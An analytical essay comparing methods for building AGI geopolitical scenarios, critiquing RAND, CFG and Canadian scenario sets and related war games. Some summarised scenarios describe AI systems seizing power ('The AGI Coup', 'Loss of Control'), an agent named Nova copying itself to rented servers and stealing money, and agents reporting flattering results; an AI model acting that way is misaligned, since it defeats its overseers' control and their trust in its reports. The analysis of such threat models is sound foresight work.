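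A team should therefore record why it dropped each combination. Every team can rule out a contradictory combination, but one team may need a plausible future that another dropped as irrelevant. The Canadian organizers kept futures in which people control ASI, although they thought such control highly unlikely, because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

The record also has to be exact, and CFG's contains two slips. The text of the open-weight rule drops futures without misuse, but its notation, "Powerful open-weight models = 1, Guardrails against misuse = 0", describes futures with misuse. The notation may give the combination to keep, although in the other rules it gives the one to remove. Both readings leave 210 combinations, but 70 of them differ. One published ending, "Decentralized Mayhem", features AI-driven cyberattacks, which suggests that the team followed the text.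 The definition of guardrails is also confusing because it covers closed models, whose guardrails can't stop someone from misusing a downloaded model.

The other problem is that the list of parameters defines a narrow US lead as less than a year, while the front-runner rule describes the same parameter as a lead of at least a year. Under the second definition, the rule would remove every future in which an American company is far ahead of everyone and no safety agreement exists. Those futures roughly match RAND's "The New '90s". The total would again be 210, but 30 of the combinations would be different.

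A careful reader can guess the intention in both cases. Another team that entered the rules into a computer might not notice the slips, since the total would look right even though the misuse futures or the American front-runner had disappeared. The slips are visible only because CFG published its definitions and rules. That openness is a good argument for the method, because anyone who disagrees with a rule can delete it and recount, which isn't possible with a workshop's unrecorded discussion.

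### Testing whether the values fit together

CFG examined its parameters in pairs and triplets. In the standard version of this step, called cross-consistency assessment, analysts take two parameters at a time and check whether each pair of values could hold in the same world. If a pair could not, they delete every full combination that contains it.

Nine yes-or-no parameters give 144 pairs of values to check, which is not much easier than reading through all 512 combinations. Checking pairs saves far more work when there are more parameters. Fourteen parameters with three or four values each can produce 15 million combinations but fewer than a thousand pairs.

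Checking conditions only in pairs can miss a problem that involves three. A clear front-runner and a narrow US lead can exist together if a treaty puts an international consortium in front, and either can exist without a treaty. The problem that CFG identified appears only when there is a clear front-runner, a narrow US lead and no treaty.

Cross-consistency assessment tests only whether the drivers' values can coexist. With cross-impact balances, a method Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle presented in 2006, analysts test whether the values support each other. As Abdelwahed and colleagues describe it, analysts estimate a score for how each driver's value influences the others, and keep the combinations in which the scores are consistent.

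Suppose analysts give positive scores to whatever pushes the United States and China toward an AI race and negative scores to whatever holds them back. A narrow American lead gets +2, the absence of a treaty +1, and a treaty −3. With a narrow lead and no treaty, the total is +3, so a combination in which the two governments stay calm fails the consistency test, though it is still possible. If there is a treaty instead, the total falls to −1, and the combination passes. The analysts repeat the test for every driver and keep a combination only if each driver has the value best supported by the scores from the others.

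This helps separate futures that could last from those that would soon change. But the scores are guesses about how governments would react to a technology that nobody has built. If the analysts gave the treaty −1 instead of −3, the total would be +1 and the race would pass the test instead of calm. The test can also discard a future that deserves attention because it is unstable, such as a short calm in which the two governments could still negotiate.

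### Fourteen drivers and 15 million combinations

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, of the US National Intelligence University, applied morphological analysis on a much larger scale in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They used 14 drivers, including the speed of AI progress, how widely advanced AI spreads, the region that develops it, and the strength of international governance. Four drivers have four possible values and ten have three, which gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations. The paper gives the total number of values as 47, but the numbers above add up to 46.

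Because 15 million futures were too many to discuss, Kilian and colleagues asked experts and other informed respondents to score each value separately. They collected 42 surveys on impact and 79 on likelihood. A fast takeoff, meaning a sudden jump in AI capability, scored highest on impact (88 out of 100) but only 45 on likelihood. Respondents also thought it more likely that advanced AI would be spread across several powers (66) than concentrated in one protected program (38), although they expected concentration to have the larger impact.

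The researchers then formed pairs of values and averaged their scores. AGI scored 51 for likelihood and a takeoff driven by open competition scored 55, so the pair scored 53. An algorithm sorted 1,120 such pairs into four groups with similar scores, and the researchers developed a future from each group. In "Balancing Act", countries turn inward and AI advances slowly. In "Accelerating Change", AI moves faster than institutions can manage. In "Shadow Intelligent Networks", general abilities emerge from many connected systems. In "Emergence", a country outside the West makes a sudden leap during an arms race.

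Averaging likelihood scores is a poor way to test whether two values are compatible. An AI arms race scored 67 and strong international governance scored 43, so that pair would average 55 regardless of whether strong governance would prevent the race. The average also isn't the probability that both happen, because two events together cannot be more likely than the less likely of them. If the scores were probabilities, AGI with a competitive takeoff could have at most 51, but its average is 53.

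Kilian and colleagues used cross-consistency assessment to remove contradictory pairs, but the example they give is a value paired with itself. They also report 1,120 pairs, although 46 values across 14 drivers form only 981 different pairs, so their total presumably includes some pairs twice.

The four futures are coherent largely because the researchers wrote them that way, since the algorithm grouped pairs by score and used no information about causes. The survey is a useful record of what respondents in 2022 considered dangerous and what they considered likely. But as a way to choose combinations, it is harder to check than CFG's four rules, though its scope is much broader.

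### Generating scenarios by automated planning

Morphological analysis and cross-impact balances produce end states, such as "narrow lead, escalating rivalry, no treaty", but not the events that lead to them. Abdelwahed and colleagues wrote a program, Polyscene, that produces sequences of events. It uses automated planning, a branch of AI in which a program searches for a series of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal.

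The analyst gives Polyscene a starting state, the possible actions with the requirements and effects of each, and a maximum number of events per story, but no goal. The program finds every outcome that an acceptable story can reach within that limit and returns one story for each. In an acceptable story, the actors have reasons for what they do, the events connect, and something the user cares about changes. The ending must also differ from what the user expected, so the program never returns the conventional future.

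In their geopolitical case study, the researchers modeled China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States as of 1 January 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, each of which could be at war or at peace, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible outcomes. A script estimated relations between the countries mainly from news data, and the program had 65 kinds of action available, ranging from public statements to attacks. Limited to five events, it reached eight outcomes. Across these outcomes, five pairs went to war. Three of those pairs exchanged strikes by the start of 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. Iran and Ukraine did not fight, nor did Russia and the United States, nor did any of the ten pairs that the program left at peace.

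This is a good match but weak evidence of foresight. Abdelwahed and colleagues set their news thresholds using data from 2020, but they published the model in 2026, when they knew which countries had fought. They offer the comparison as an illustration rather than a separate test. The stories also match events less well than the outcomes do. In the story that ends with Russia attacking Ukraine, Ukraine first appeals to Iran for support. In the simplest story of a war between Iran and the United States, Iran strikes first, but in June 2025 the United States struck first.

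Raising the budget from four events to seven increases the number of outcomes reached from five to eleven. Only the larger set includes a war between Russia and Ukraine alongside one between Iran and the United States, as happened in June 2025. In a second case study, on shipping, five events were too few to reach the factory stoppages that followed attacks on ships in the Red Sea. A larger budget also takes more time and memory.

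The program can work through far more combinations than a workshop can, and an analyst can run it again when the news changes. It also doesn't favor familiar futures over strange ones. But it can use only the actions the analyst has described. When drought reduced traffic through the Panama Canal, one shipping line moved cargo across Panama by train. Polyscene could not produce that story because the model had no railway.

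Neither case study concerns AGI, which would be harder to model. For conflicts, the researchers could rely on an existing catalogue of how states deal with each other. They had none for shipping, so they took 17 actions from several sources and decided each action's requirements and effects themselves. An analyst modeling AGI would have to decide what it takes to build one, how it changes a rival's position, and whether an AI system can be an actor with aims of its own. If the analyst left out actions in which AI systems disobey their developers, the program would not find "The AGI Coup" even if it searched every combination.

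## Selecting a few scenarios and writing them

Combining uncertainties can produce hundreds of possible futures, but an official will read perhaps five. The three teams used different rules to decide which futures to write up. Readers who know a team's rule can work out what kind of future it left out.

### Three rules for choosing

Pavel and colleagues chose scenarios for their potential impact and included tail risks, which are improbable outcomes with extreme consequences. They had to rely on judgment, since nobody can measure the impact of something that hasn't happened. According to a footnote, the scenarios are the ones their interviewees paid most attention to and thought most consequential. Pavel and colleagues admit that these interviewees, mostly AI experts, may have had blind spots that carried over into the selection. A specialist in food supply or Indian foreign policy might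 have suggested other scenarios.

This rule leaves out dull futures. For example, AGI might spread slowly through offices and hospitals and raise incomes everywhere by similar amounts, with little effect on which countries lead. A government that had spent heavily to win an AGI race would want to know about that future, but none of the eight scenarios describes it. "A Bright Winter", one of the endings in CFG's *The future of AI*, comes closer. In it, progress stalls and AI stocks crash, but cheap AI tools keep spreading and most people have time to adapt.

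In *AI National Security Scenarios*, the Canadian organizers looked for neglected security risks, which were mostly extreme cases. They treated a plateau in AI and continued fast progress as nearly the same, since people living through a plateau could not rule out a coming breakthrough. They also did not use AGI as an end state, because they argue that an AGI's owner could run many copies of it at high speed and ASI would follow almost immediately.

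Their rule produced five scenarios for 2030. In "AI Stall", AI stops improving but businesses keep adopting it. In "Precarious Precipice", AI outperforms people at a growing share of computer work and might jump to AGI at any time. The other three involve ASI. Two or more owners control ASIs in "Hypercompetition", one owner does in "Hyperpower", and nobody does in "Rogue ASI".

The Canadian scenarios skip AGI, whereas in several of RAND's, governments live with it long enough to build alliances and armed forces around it. If the Canadian organizers are right to skip it, "Cold War 2" might describe only a few months. But if something slows the step from AGI to ASI, they have left out what could be a long and dangerous period. CFG's "Take-off" suggests that a shortage of computing power could slow it. Early in that story, AI agents double the pace of work on algorithms, but overall innovation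 rises only 1.5 times because the companies can't run more experiments. Those figures are assumptions, so they can't settle the dispute. A team that takes both views seriously needs at least one scenario for each.

The Canadian rule also leaves little room for scenarios in which AI is fairly weak but hard to control. The organizers reasoned that people can control less capable systems more easily, and that controllable systems will spread further and so create more misuse. CFG's "Diplomacy" describes a weak AI that escapes control. A user tells a commercial agent named Nova to make fast profits from cryptocurrency. Nova copies itself to rented servers and collects about $140,000, mostly by fraud and theft, before its developer and the US military's cyber command shut it down. The sum is trivial, but the escape frightens governments into cooperating.

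CFG wanted its scenarios to differ clearly from one another. It looked for distinct clusters among the combinations it had not excluded, and for futures it considered "must-have". In this way, it narrowed about ten archetypes, or broad types of future, to five scenarios and gave each two endings.

| Scenario | Main story | First ending | Second ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Data and money run short, and small, cheap models spread | A Bright Winter: a market crash, then steady everyday use | Decentralized Mayhem: progress resumes, and criminals exploit a powerful downloadable model |
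| Big AI | A few American companies dominate with capable agents that still need supervision | The Agent Economy: European and open models give users an alternative | Silicon Blackmail: American companies use the threat of leaving Europe to resist regulation |
| Diplomacy | Nova's escape leads governments to cooperate | Licensed Utopia: a treaty licenses and taxes developers of advanced AI | Unstable Pause: the United States and China start to loosen their limits |
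| Arms Race | The United States and China run secret state projects | Hot War: China invades Taiwan | Multipolar World: a blockade of Taiwan ends in an uneasy truce |
| Take-off | AI takes over its own development and then runs whole organizations | The Cognitive Revolution: people prosper but no longer steer events | Loss of Control: AI systems seize power and build a successor |

Choosing scenarios that are far apart makes a set easier to remember but leaves out the futures in between, such as a half-hearted arms race alongside a partial treaty. The "must-have" test favors familiar futures, because a team can hardly find a future indispensable unless it already knows that future well. Schelling warned planners about this habit of favoring the familiar.

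The paired endings also depend on a different kind of factor in each scenario. In "Arms Race", Beijing chooses between an invasion and a blockade, and other governments could try to influence that choice. In "Plateau", the endings depend on whether one huge training run works, which governments can prepare for but not influence. In the second ending, the plateau is over. In "Take-off", the endings depend on whether the AI systems really shared their developers' aims, which the people in the story can't tell until it is too late.

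### How many to keep

The number of scenarios limits what readers can do with them. An official comparing four policies must think through 20 cases with the five Canadian scenarios, 32 with RAND's eight and 40 with CFG's ten endings. Eight short scenarios work well as a catalogue for looking up the future that worries a reader. A team that wants to discuss every case in a day needs fewer scenarios or, as in Ottawa, several groups working at once.

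Very small sets have their own problems. Readers may take two scenarios as the good future and the bad one. If three scenarios range from slow to fast progress, readers may treat the middle one as the forecast. *AI 2027* has two endings, the second a more hopeful branch written after the first and starting from roughly the same premises. The pair shows how much could depend on later events, but a reader who doubts the shared opening has no reason to accept either ending. CFG's ten endings have a milder form of this problem because they rest on only five openings.

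The Canadian organizers kept their main set of scenarios small by treating some variations as versions of a single scenario. *AI National Security Scenarios* lists versions of "Hyperpower" in which the single ASI belongs to the American government, an American company, the Chinese government, a Chinese company, another country or an international organization. A group can discuss the main scenario first and bring in a version when it matters who owns the ASI.

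### RAND's eight scenarios

Pavel and colleagues describe the future world of each scenario in a one-page vignette, then state the scenario's assumptions. This lets readers picture that world and dispute the assumptions.

| Scenario | Outcome | Main assumption | Historical analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several countries build AGI, but the United States and its allies gain most | Allies restrict chips and data together and adopt AGI quickly | The internet, which the United States spread first among its allies |
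| Cold War 2 | The United States and China have about equal AGI and compete for influence | AGI stays expensive, but neither country can deny it to the other | The Cold War arms race |
| The Wild Frontier | Many groups have AGI, and governments struggle to cope | AGI is cheap and easy to copy | Fears in the 1960s that many states would get nuclear weapons |
| The Corked Bottle | A treaty slows AGI, but both powers cheat | A serious accident happens early enough to prompt a treaty | Cold War nuclear treaties |
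| The New '90s | The United States leads by more than a year and controls access | AGI favors attackers, so Washington takes control, and rivals cannot catch up | American dominance after the Cold War |
| Authoritarian Advantage | China gains influence while the United States deals with unrest | AGI suits centralized governments better than democracies | Cold War fears that Soviet planning would outperform markets |
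| The AGI Coup | AI systems work together to take power from people | Safeguards fail, and the systems can cooperate | A military coup, though only loosely |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | China threatens force to avoid falling behind for good | Beijing thinks an American lead would be permanent and that force could prevent it | Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor |

Some of the scenarios' assumptions conflict. In "Authoritarian Advantage", AGI solves a problem for dictators, whose subordinates tell them what they want to hear. Pavel and colleagues suppose that an AGI adviser would be loyal and presumably truthful. "The AGI Coup" assumes that developers cannot make AGI loyal. A set of alternative scenarios can include both assumptions, but they can't both hold for the same systems, so a reader who finds one convincing should doubt the other. A loyal AI system may also not be truthful, because a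 ruler who rewards it for loyalty could train another flatterer. In CFG's "Take-off", AI agents similarly learn to report promising results because researchers like hearing them.

"The AGI Coup" also fits poorly in its place in the grid. RAND files it under development led by one actor, but the vignette opens with several companies racing each other, and the safeguards are weak because the race makes them hurry. A single developer with no competitors might take more care, so a reader who relied on the grid could draw the wrong lesson about centralization.

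### "Cold War 2", link by link

A reader can check a vignette by putting its events in order and asking what has to be true for each one to follow. The table does this for "Cold War 2". The events and most of the assumptions come from Pavel and colleagues, but the division into links and several of the possible breaks are illustrative.

| Event | What has to be true | What would break the link |
|---|---|---|
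| Only large companies and states build AGI | It still takes costly data centers, chips and power | A cheap training method, which would lead toward "The Wild Frontier" |
| The United States and China reach about the same level | Attempts to deny each other chips and research fail | Controls that hold, which would lead toward "The New '90s" |
| The United States loses its clear economic and military edge | Equal AGI offsets older American advantages | Allies, bases and experience keep their value |
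| Both countries build AGI into their armed forces and sell it abroad | Each fears that the other will gain if it slows down | Inspections that both sides trust, or an accident that frightens both |
| They cannot agree on safety, and an accidental clash becomes more likely | Rivalry leaves no room for even narrow agreements | Crisis talks that continue despite the rivalry |

The third link is the weakest. According to the vignette, AI has had a leveling effect, but neither the vignette nor the discussion explains why. If both countries gain the same new capability, the one that was ahead might well stay ahead. A writer could fix this by adding a cause, for example that China has more factories and can turn AGI's designs into drones and ships faster. CFG's "Arms Race" gives China advantages in drone hardware, manufacturing and electricity. A critic could then check the cause against how quickly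 the two countries actually build drones.

The Cold War is a good precedent for the fourth link, since the arms race tied technology closely to political competition, but it is a poor one for the fifth. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other deeply and still negotiated treaties limiting nuclear weapons, which Pavel and colleagues use as precedents for "The Corked Bottle". The Cold War is therefore not evidence that rivals will fail to agree. It also offers little guidance on the contest for foreign customers, because the two blocs traded far less with each other than the United States and China do.

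An analogy is more useful when the writer applies it to a single step in a scenario. For example, critics can test a claim drawn from the Cold War that rivals with similar weapons will refuse safety agreements, and the history of arms control counts against it. Calling a whole scenario "like the Cold War" sounds persuasive but is hard to test.

### "Mushroom Cloud Computing", link by link

This chain begins with an American lead in AI. Beijing sees the lead growing, American forces changing and its access to advanced chips shrinking. It concludes that its power is declining and that whoever builds AGI first could keep the advantage permanently. It therefore steps up its efforts to control Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, and threatens to use force. The confrontation could then escalate beyond control.

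The first important assumption is that Chinese leaders believe second place would be permanent and damaging. If they expected a close follower to get most of the benefits of AI, they could wait. Washington can influence this belief to some extent, for example by offering China limited access to AGI, though this would give up part of its lead.

Beijing must also believe that force would help. RAND assumes that whoever controls the key points in the AI supply chain can hold back a rival's program, but acknowledges that this may be wrong. CFG gives Beijing a clearer motive in "Arms Race". China probably could not capture Taiwan's chip factories in working order, but export controls already keep it from buying their best chips, so losing the factories would hurt the United States more. This motive is weaker if the United States has built enough factories elsewhere or has stockpiled the chips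 it needs.

Even then, Chinese leaders would have to think that falling behind is worse than risking nuclear war and losing much of their foreign trade.

RAND files "Mushroom Cloud Computing" under futures in which AGI development halts, but the vignette ends with a threat and a possible war, and leaves out the last step, in which development halts. For that to happen, someone would have to destroy enough chip factories or data centers, and the surviving developers would have to be unable or unwilling to continue with the chips they had. In CFG's "Hot War", Taiwanese chip factories explode and both powers strike data centers, yet AI systems still run much of the war. A real war might also lead governments to spend more on AI. Listing the events in order exposes the missing step, which is easy to overlook when the vignette reads smoothly.

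The historical cases support different links in the chain. Pearl Harbor supports the one about beliefs. Pavel and colleagues also cite the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 and Stuxnet, a cyberattack on Iran's nuclear facilities. In both, stronger states acted to stop a weaker one from gaining a dangerous capability, whereas in the scenario the country that is behind threatens force. Iraq and Stuxnet would be better precedents for an American attack on a Chinese AI project, which none of the eight scenarios describes.

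A state could also use sabotage like Stuxnet instead of invading. *AI National Security Scenarios* cites a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in which rival powers deter any bid for AI dominance by being ready to sabotage it. If China could quietly disable American data centers, it would have less reason to threaten Taiwan. But sabotage might also provoke the war it was meant to avoid, so a writer who adds this option has to follow both possibilities.

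### What a longer story adds

CFG's "Arms Race" has much in common with these two vignettes, but it is many times longer and gives dates for its events. In 2026, an American company's AI finds unknown flaws in widely used software, and the US president starts a secret project with the three leading AI companies. China merges its own developers into a state consortium. In 2027, Chinese spies steal several American models and China catches up, but it falls behind again because it has weaker infrastructure and less practical know-how. By 2028, American AI may be about to become superhuman. Beijing proposes a pause on military AI and links it to Taiwan, and Washington refuses because neither side could verify the other's compliance. A month later, China invades Taiwan in one ending and blockades it in the other.

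RAND's two scenarios become stages of a single story here. The two countries are evenly matched in mid-2027, as in "Cold War 2", and a year later China is desperate, as in "Mushroom Cloud Computing". An official who read the vignettes separately might prepare for only one of them, but the longer story shows how the first could lead to the second. It also suggests that a stolen model may close the gap only briefly.

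The order of events also shows the actors' strategy. Chinese spies decide in 2026 to break into the leading American company but wait until 2027, because the Americans would tighten security after a first theft and the later models would be worth more. A vignette would say only that a rival steals the model, while this longer account shows a security official that a year without a theft doesn't prove the defenses are working.

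Dates in a scenario show when preparations have to be ready. In July 2028, Washington turns down the pause because it can't verify one. In the "Multipolar World" ending, governments hope that tamper-proof chips will make verification possible, but replacing the existing chips would take another two years. A government that wanted the option of a pause in 2028 would therefore have had to start work on verification long before. RAND's discussion of "The Corked Bottle" makes the general point that monitoring is hard, but it gives no dates, so readers can't tell when that work would need to begin.

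A longer story also makes more claims that may be wrong, and the added detail can make it seem more likely than it is. Readers may argue about the date of the theft and never discuss whether parity is dangerous. The story can also depart from the team's method. CFG excluded futures in which the two governments race before AI can speed up its own development, but in "Arms Race" hacking skills prompt the American project, and AI agents greatly accelerate research only later. The world at the end of the story may still satisfy the exclusion rule, since a combination of drivers describes a state of affairs without specifying the order of events.

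RAND's writers worked backward from a fixed result, whereas the *AI 2027* team wrote forward one period at a time, with no particular ending in mind, then scrapped the draft and repeated the process. Starting from the result guarantees a varied set, but writers may be tempted to skip a step that is hard to explain, such as the halt in "Mushroom Cloud Computing". Writing forward forces each event to follow from the last, but a doubtful guess in the first chapter can shape everything after it. A team with limited time could write short vignettes for the whole set, then write forward only the one or two that a decision depends on.

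### Whose gains and losses

"The New '90s" is a success in RAND's grid because the United States gains power. *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a more extreme version of that world in "Hyperpower", where the American government may be the sole owner of ASI, and warns of global tyranny. In CFG's "Silicon Blackmail", American companies have the best AI and start suspending their services in Europe during a dispute over regulation. The three scenarios differ in how capable the AI is and who owns it, but the United States is dominant in all of them. Whether that dominance is considered good depends largely on where the writer is based.

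RAND's grid also has no column for what other countries lose, because Pavel and colleagues merged the outcome in which both sides gain power over everyone else into two others. "Cold War 2" seems to be an example. It is in the adversaries' column because China catches up with the United States, but both powers also use AGI to make other countries dependent on them.

Europe plays a much larger part in CFG's scenarios than in RAND's. In RAND's "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", European regulators help the United States create a common approach and keep AGI from rivals. In most of CFG's scenarios, relations between Europe and the United States deteriorate, and in "Take-off" Europe moves closer to China. An American official could use these stories to test whether it is safe to assume that allies will cooperate. European readers should be wary of a different bias, because several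 endings give Europe a flattering role. It produces a competitive AI company in "The Agent Economy" and becomes one of three power blocs in "Multipolar World", after persuading the United States and China that it needs its own advanced AI to monitor theirs.

The Canadian scenarios contain little about Canada. They sort futures by the danger to people in general, and Canada's viewpoint appears mainly in the advice. If the leading AI powers won't cooperate, *AI National Security Scenarios* recommends that other governments prepare agreements for them to join later. It also argues that even citizens of established democracies might be safer if an international body that included rival military powers controlled the strongest AI, because each power could threaten to retaliate if another tried to seize it. The argument suits a country that is unlikely to own ASI. That doesn't make it wrong, but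 an American official would want to know why Washington should give up a lead it already had.

China appears in all three sets, mostly as a competitor whose motives outsiders have to guess. Officials in Beijing would probably count "Authoritarian Advantage" as a success and "The New '90s" among their worst cases. They might also want to sort the scenarios by different criteria, such as whether AGI strengthens or weakens the Communist Party's control at home. India has no role in RAND's vignettes, and in CFG's "Arms Race" it appears as a mediator alongside the United Kingdom. Officials in Delhi might find it more useful to ask first whether India can build AGI, rent it from both powers or only choose between them.

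Rewriting a scenario from another capital is a quick way to find what its viewpoint hides. Here is "Cold War 2" as officials in Seoul might experience it, with invented details:

> South Korea's ministries and armed forces run on American AGI because Washington made this a condition of its protection. The country's largest Chinese customers buy only from suppliers that use Chinese AGI. Each power offers better terms to countries that drop the other's systems, and Seoul has about a year before switching becomes too expensive. When an American and a Chinese robot submarine collide near Taiwan, Seoul has a few hours to decide whether American forces may use their Korean bases, and neither power will reveal what its AGI advises.

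The balance between Washington and Beijing is the same as in RAND's version, but South Korea faces new decisions. Its government has to work out whether it can afford to run both systems, whether it could bargain for access together with Japan and Europe, and whether its own experts could judge a crisis without advice from a foreign AGI. The rewritten scenario also depends on countries being unable to switch easily from one power's AGI to the other's, an assumption that hardly matters in the original. If switching were easy, South Korea could threaten to leave either supplier to get better terms.

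## Testing scenarios with experts and in games

Writers who check their own scenarios will miss whatever they cannot imagine, so all three teams consulted other people. RAND interviewed experts one at a time, the Canadian organizers brought about 30 people together for a day, and CFG had an expert group. Other researchers have turned similar scenarios into games, in which players must respond to a crisis as well as discuss it.

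### RAND's interviews

Pavel and colleagues drafted a few scenarios and then held 26 semistructured interviews, which follow a list of questions but leave room for discussion. They sought prominent commentators, especially those who had written about AI, technology and geopolitics together. Some interviewees were former policymakers. Each interview was confidential and lasted about an hour.

The interviewer asked whether humanity was on a path to AGI, then described several ways AGI could be governed. The protocol refers to four outcomes but lists five. The experts said which outcome they thought most likely, which they would prefer, and what other scenarios policymakers should consider. They also considered two variations. In one, private companies lead AI development and the US government struggles to understand or influence them. In the other, the government takes over AI development,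 for example by nationalizing the computers needed to train models.

The experts saw only this early list, so the interviews did not test the eight scenarios that RAND published. The table matches the two sets approximately.

| Outcome shown to the experts | Closest published scenario | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| New Renaissance: people keep AGI under control and use it for discovery | None | "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads" also has scientific breakthroughs, but the allies try to deny AGI to their rivals |
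| The Corked Bottle: people judge AGI too dangerous and halt it | The Corked Bottle | The halt becomes a treaty that both powers break |
| The New AI-Driven Enlightenment: AGI wins, and nobody can govern it | The AGI Coup | AI systems work together to take power |
| The SuperAGIPower: one country or alliance controls AGI | The New '90s and Authoritarian Advantage | American and Chinese dominance become separate scenarios |
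| Anarchy: groups other than states use AGI, and states weaken | The Wild Frontier | Very little |

"Cold War 2" and "Mushroom Cloud Computing", which are both about rivalry between the United States and China, have no counterpart in the early list. The interviews probably contributed to their addition. Virtually all the experts ranked China second in AI, and they thought cooperation on AGI was unlikely to succeed if the two powers distrusted each other. But Pavel and colleagues also revised the scenarios after further reading, and they don't say which changes came from the interviews.

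The revision removed "New Renaissance", the only outcome in which AGI is simply good for humanity. That outcome leaves open which country benefits, so it would have been hard to place in a grid sorted by who gains power. The eight published scenarios also omit another peaceful possibility. Some experts favored a "CERN for AI", a single international body that would develop AGI, named after the European physics laboratory. Others doubted that it could work and wanted the United States to keep a permanent lead with trusted partners, a view that resembles two of the published scenarios.

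Asking the experts which outcome was most likely could be useful even in an exploratory study, because they then had to explain which factors would lead to it. Pavel and colleagues summarize these factors but don't publish how many experts chose each outcome, such as "Anarchy". The labels "Governance Wins" and "Governance Loses" may also have influenced the answers.

RAND says that its reliance on AI experts may have shaped the scenarios, and several of the most important assumptions are not technical. China specialists could better judge whether Beijing would risk a war to avoid falling behind, and scholars of dictatorships could better judge whether a ruler would listen to an honest machine. RAND did interview some geopolitical thinkers, but an hour's conversation about governance probably didn't test such assumptions closely.

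### The Ottawa workshop

According to *AI National Security Scenarios*, the Canadian organizers sent participants a background paper on the scenarios in advance. Participants then discussed them in breakout groups, and facilitators from Policy Horizons Canada, the government's foresight office, led two of the groups. The Chatham House Rule allowed people to repeat what they heard but not reveal who had said it, which lets officials speak more freely. Participants could later comment on a draft of the report.

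Some participants disputed the scenarios' assumptions, including the one in "Hyperpower" that whoever owns the only ASI has "effective omnipotence" over everyone else. They argued that supply chains, energy and costs would still limit the owner, and that many global problems persist for lack of political will, which an ASI would not necessarily create. If they are right, other states would have more time to respond than the scenario suggests. The organizers could write another version in which the owner of the ASI is very powerful but short of electricity.

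Participants also thought of moves that the scenario's narrative does not describe. The owner might sign an agreement with its adversary, pretend to destroy the ASI and continue to use it in secret. Rivals might launch a nuclear strike before the gap grew too wide. Participants stressed that belief alone that someone had ASI could lead to conflict, much as RAND's "Mushroom Cloud Computing" argues. Canadian officials and researchers find this plausible, but their agreement is not evidence about how Beijing or Washington would behave.

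Workshop participants discussed "Hyperpower" twice, once with an American owner and once with a Chinese one. They named many dangers of an American ASI, including nuclear war and a military coup, but also debated its benefits. They named no benefits of a Chinese ASI, and some called it the worst thing that could possibly happen. Several assumed that the United States, as an ally, would share Canada's values. When asked what would happen if American politics changed that, some said the pragmatic course was to hope to be on the Americans' good side.

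The technology is the same in both versions, so the contrast comes largely from participants' beliefs about the two governments. A workshop in Beijing or Delhi would probably have produced a different contrast. The discussion is therefore weak evidence of how China would use ASI, but it reveals an assumption about the United States that Canadian plans may depend on.

The report attributes most views to "some" or "several" participants without counting them, so readers can't tell common opinions from rare ones. Organizers also choose whom to invite to a panel, and people who consider AGI far-fetched are less likely to be invited or to come. This applies to CFG's expert group as much as to the workshop. Discussion of "Rogue ASI" was also limited, because participants said they might be unable to imagine the risks such a system would pose.

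### RAND's "Day After" exercises

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated game in which participants play decision-makers facing a scripted crisis. RAND has run hundreds of simulations of AI crises for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and foreign partners, according to its web page *"Day After" AGI Games*.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants, led by a simulated national security adviser, discuss options from their staffs and recommend to the US president how to respond. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a program to build AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a performance threshold that it considers AGI, and asks for direct government support.

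RAND intends the crisis in each exercise to serve also as a signpost on the way to a transformative AI future, which partly makes up for the lack of signposts in its eight scenarios. But the players found these two signposts hard to interpret. They had to judge whether China could really build AGI in a year and whether the American company's claim was true. "The New '90s" tells its readers that the United States is more than a year ahead, but officials living through that scenario would have to work out the size of the lead themselves, perhaps from equally doubtful reports.

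Predd and colleagues found that participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage favored a more aggressive response, which would require the US government to bypass its usual procedures. Participants who worried more about falling behind China wanted to slow it down or speed up American companies, while those who worried more about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

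A written scenario usually leaves out this disagreement, because the writer has to choose one response for each government. Two Moonshots suggests that the belief behind Beijing's threats in "Mushroom Cloud Computing" would make American officials more willing to take risks too. Players also suggested measures that RAND's vignettes do not mention, such as giving AI companies access to classified data.

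The exercise can show how Americans might want to respond, but not how Beijing would react. China's program is scripted, and the company's request apparently is too, regardless of what the players recommended in the first turn. The participants also brought their own definitions of AGI. Those who considered AGI decisive may already have been more worried about China, in which case giving them another definition might not have changed their advice.

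Later reports in the series share the main title *Infinite Potential*. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) cover four runs of Robot Insurgency, in which players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a group of the president's most senior security officials. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) cover ten runs of Viral Uplift, in which a virus designed by AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. Its 119 participants included senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. RAND could use such a crisis to examine an assumption of "The Corked Bottle", that a serious accident would lead rival governments to negotiate. A fair test would also need players to represent those rival governments.

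### Intelligence Rising

In the game Intelligence Rising, separate players represent the rivals, usually in four teams that play the US government, the Chinese government and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play in total.

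Each turn, every team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among AI projects. The teams commit to their moves without knowing the others' choices, and they can keep some moves secret afterwards. A facilitator then uses each team's budget, its scores for soft, hard and cyber power, and sometimes dice to decide what happens. Research moves the teams toward "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that builds it rolls dice to find out whether the AI is safe.

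In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from reaching this last stage. Sometimes the attackers were China and its company, and sometimes the United States and one of its companies. The first case resembles "Mushroom Cloud Computing". RAND's analysts left the second out of their scenarios, but it came up in the games because someone had to play a United States that was losing.

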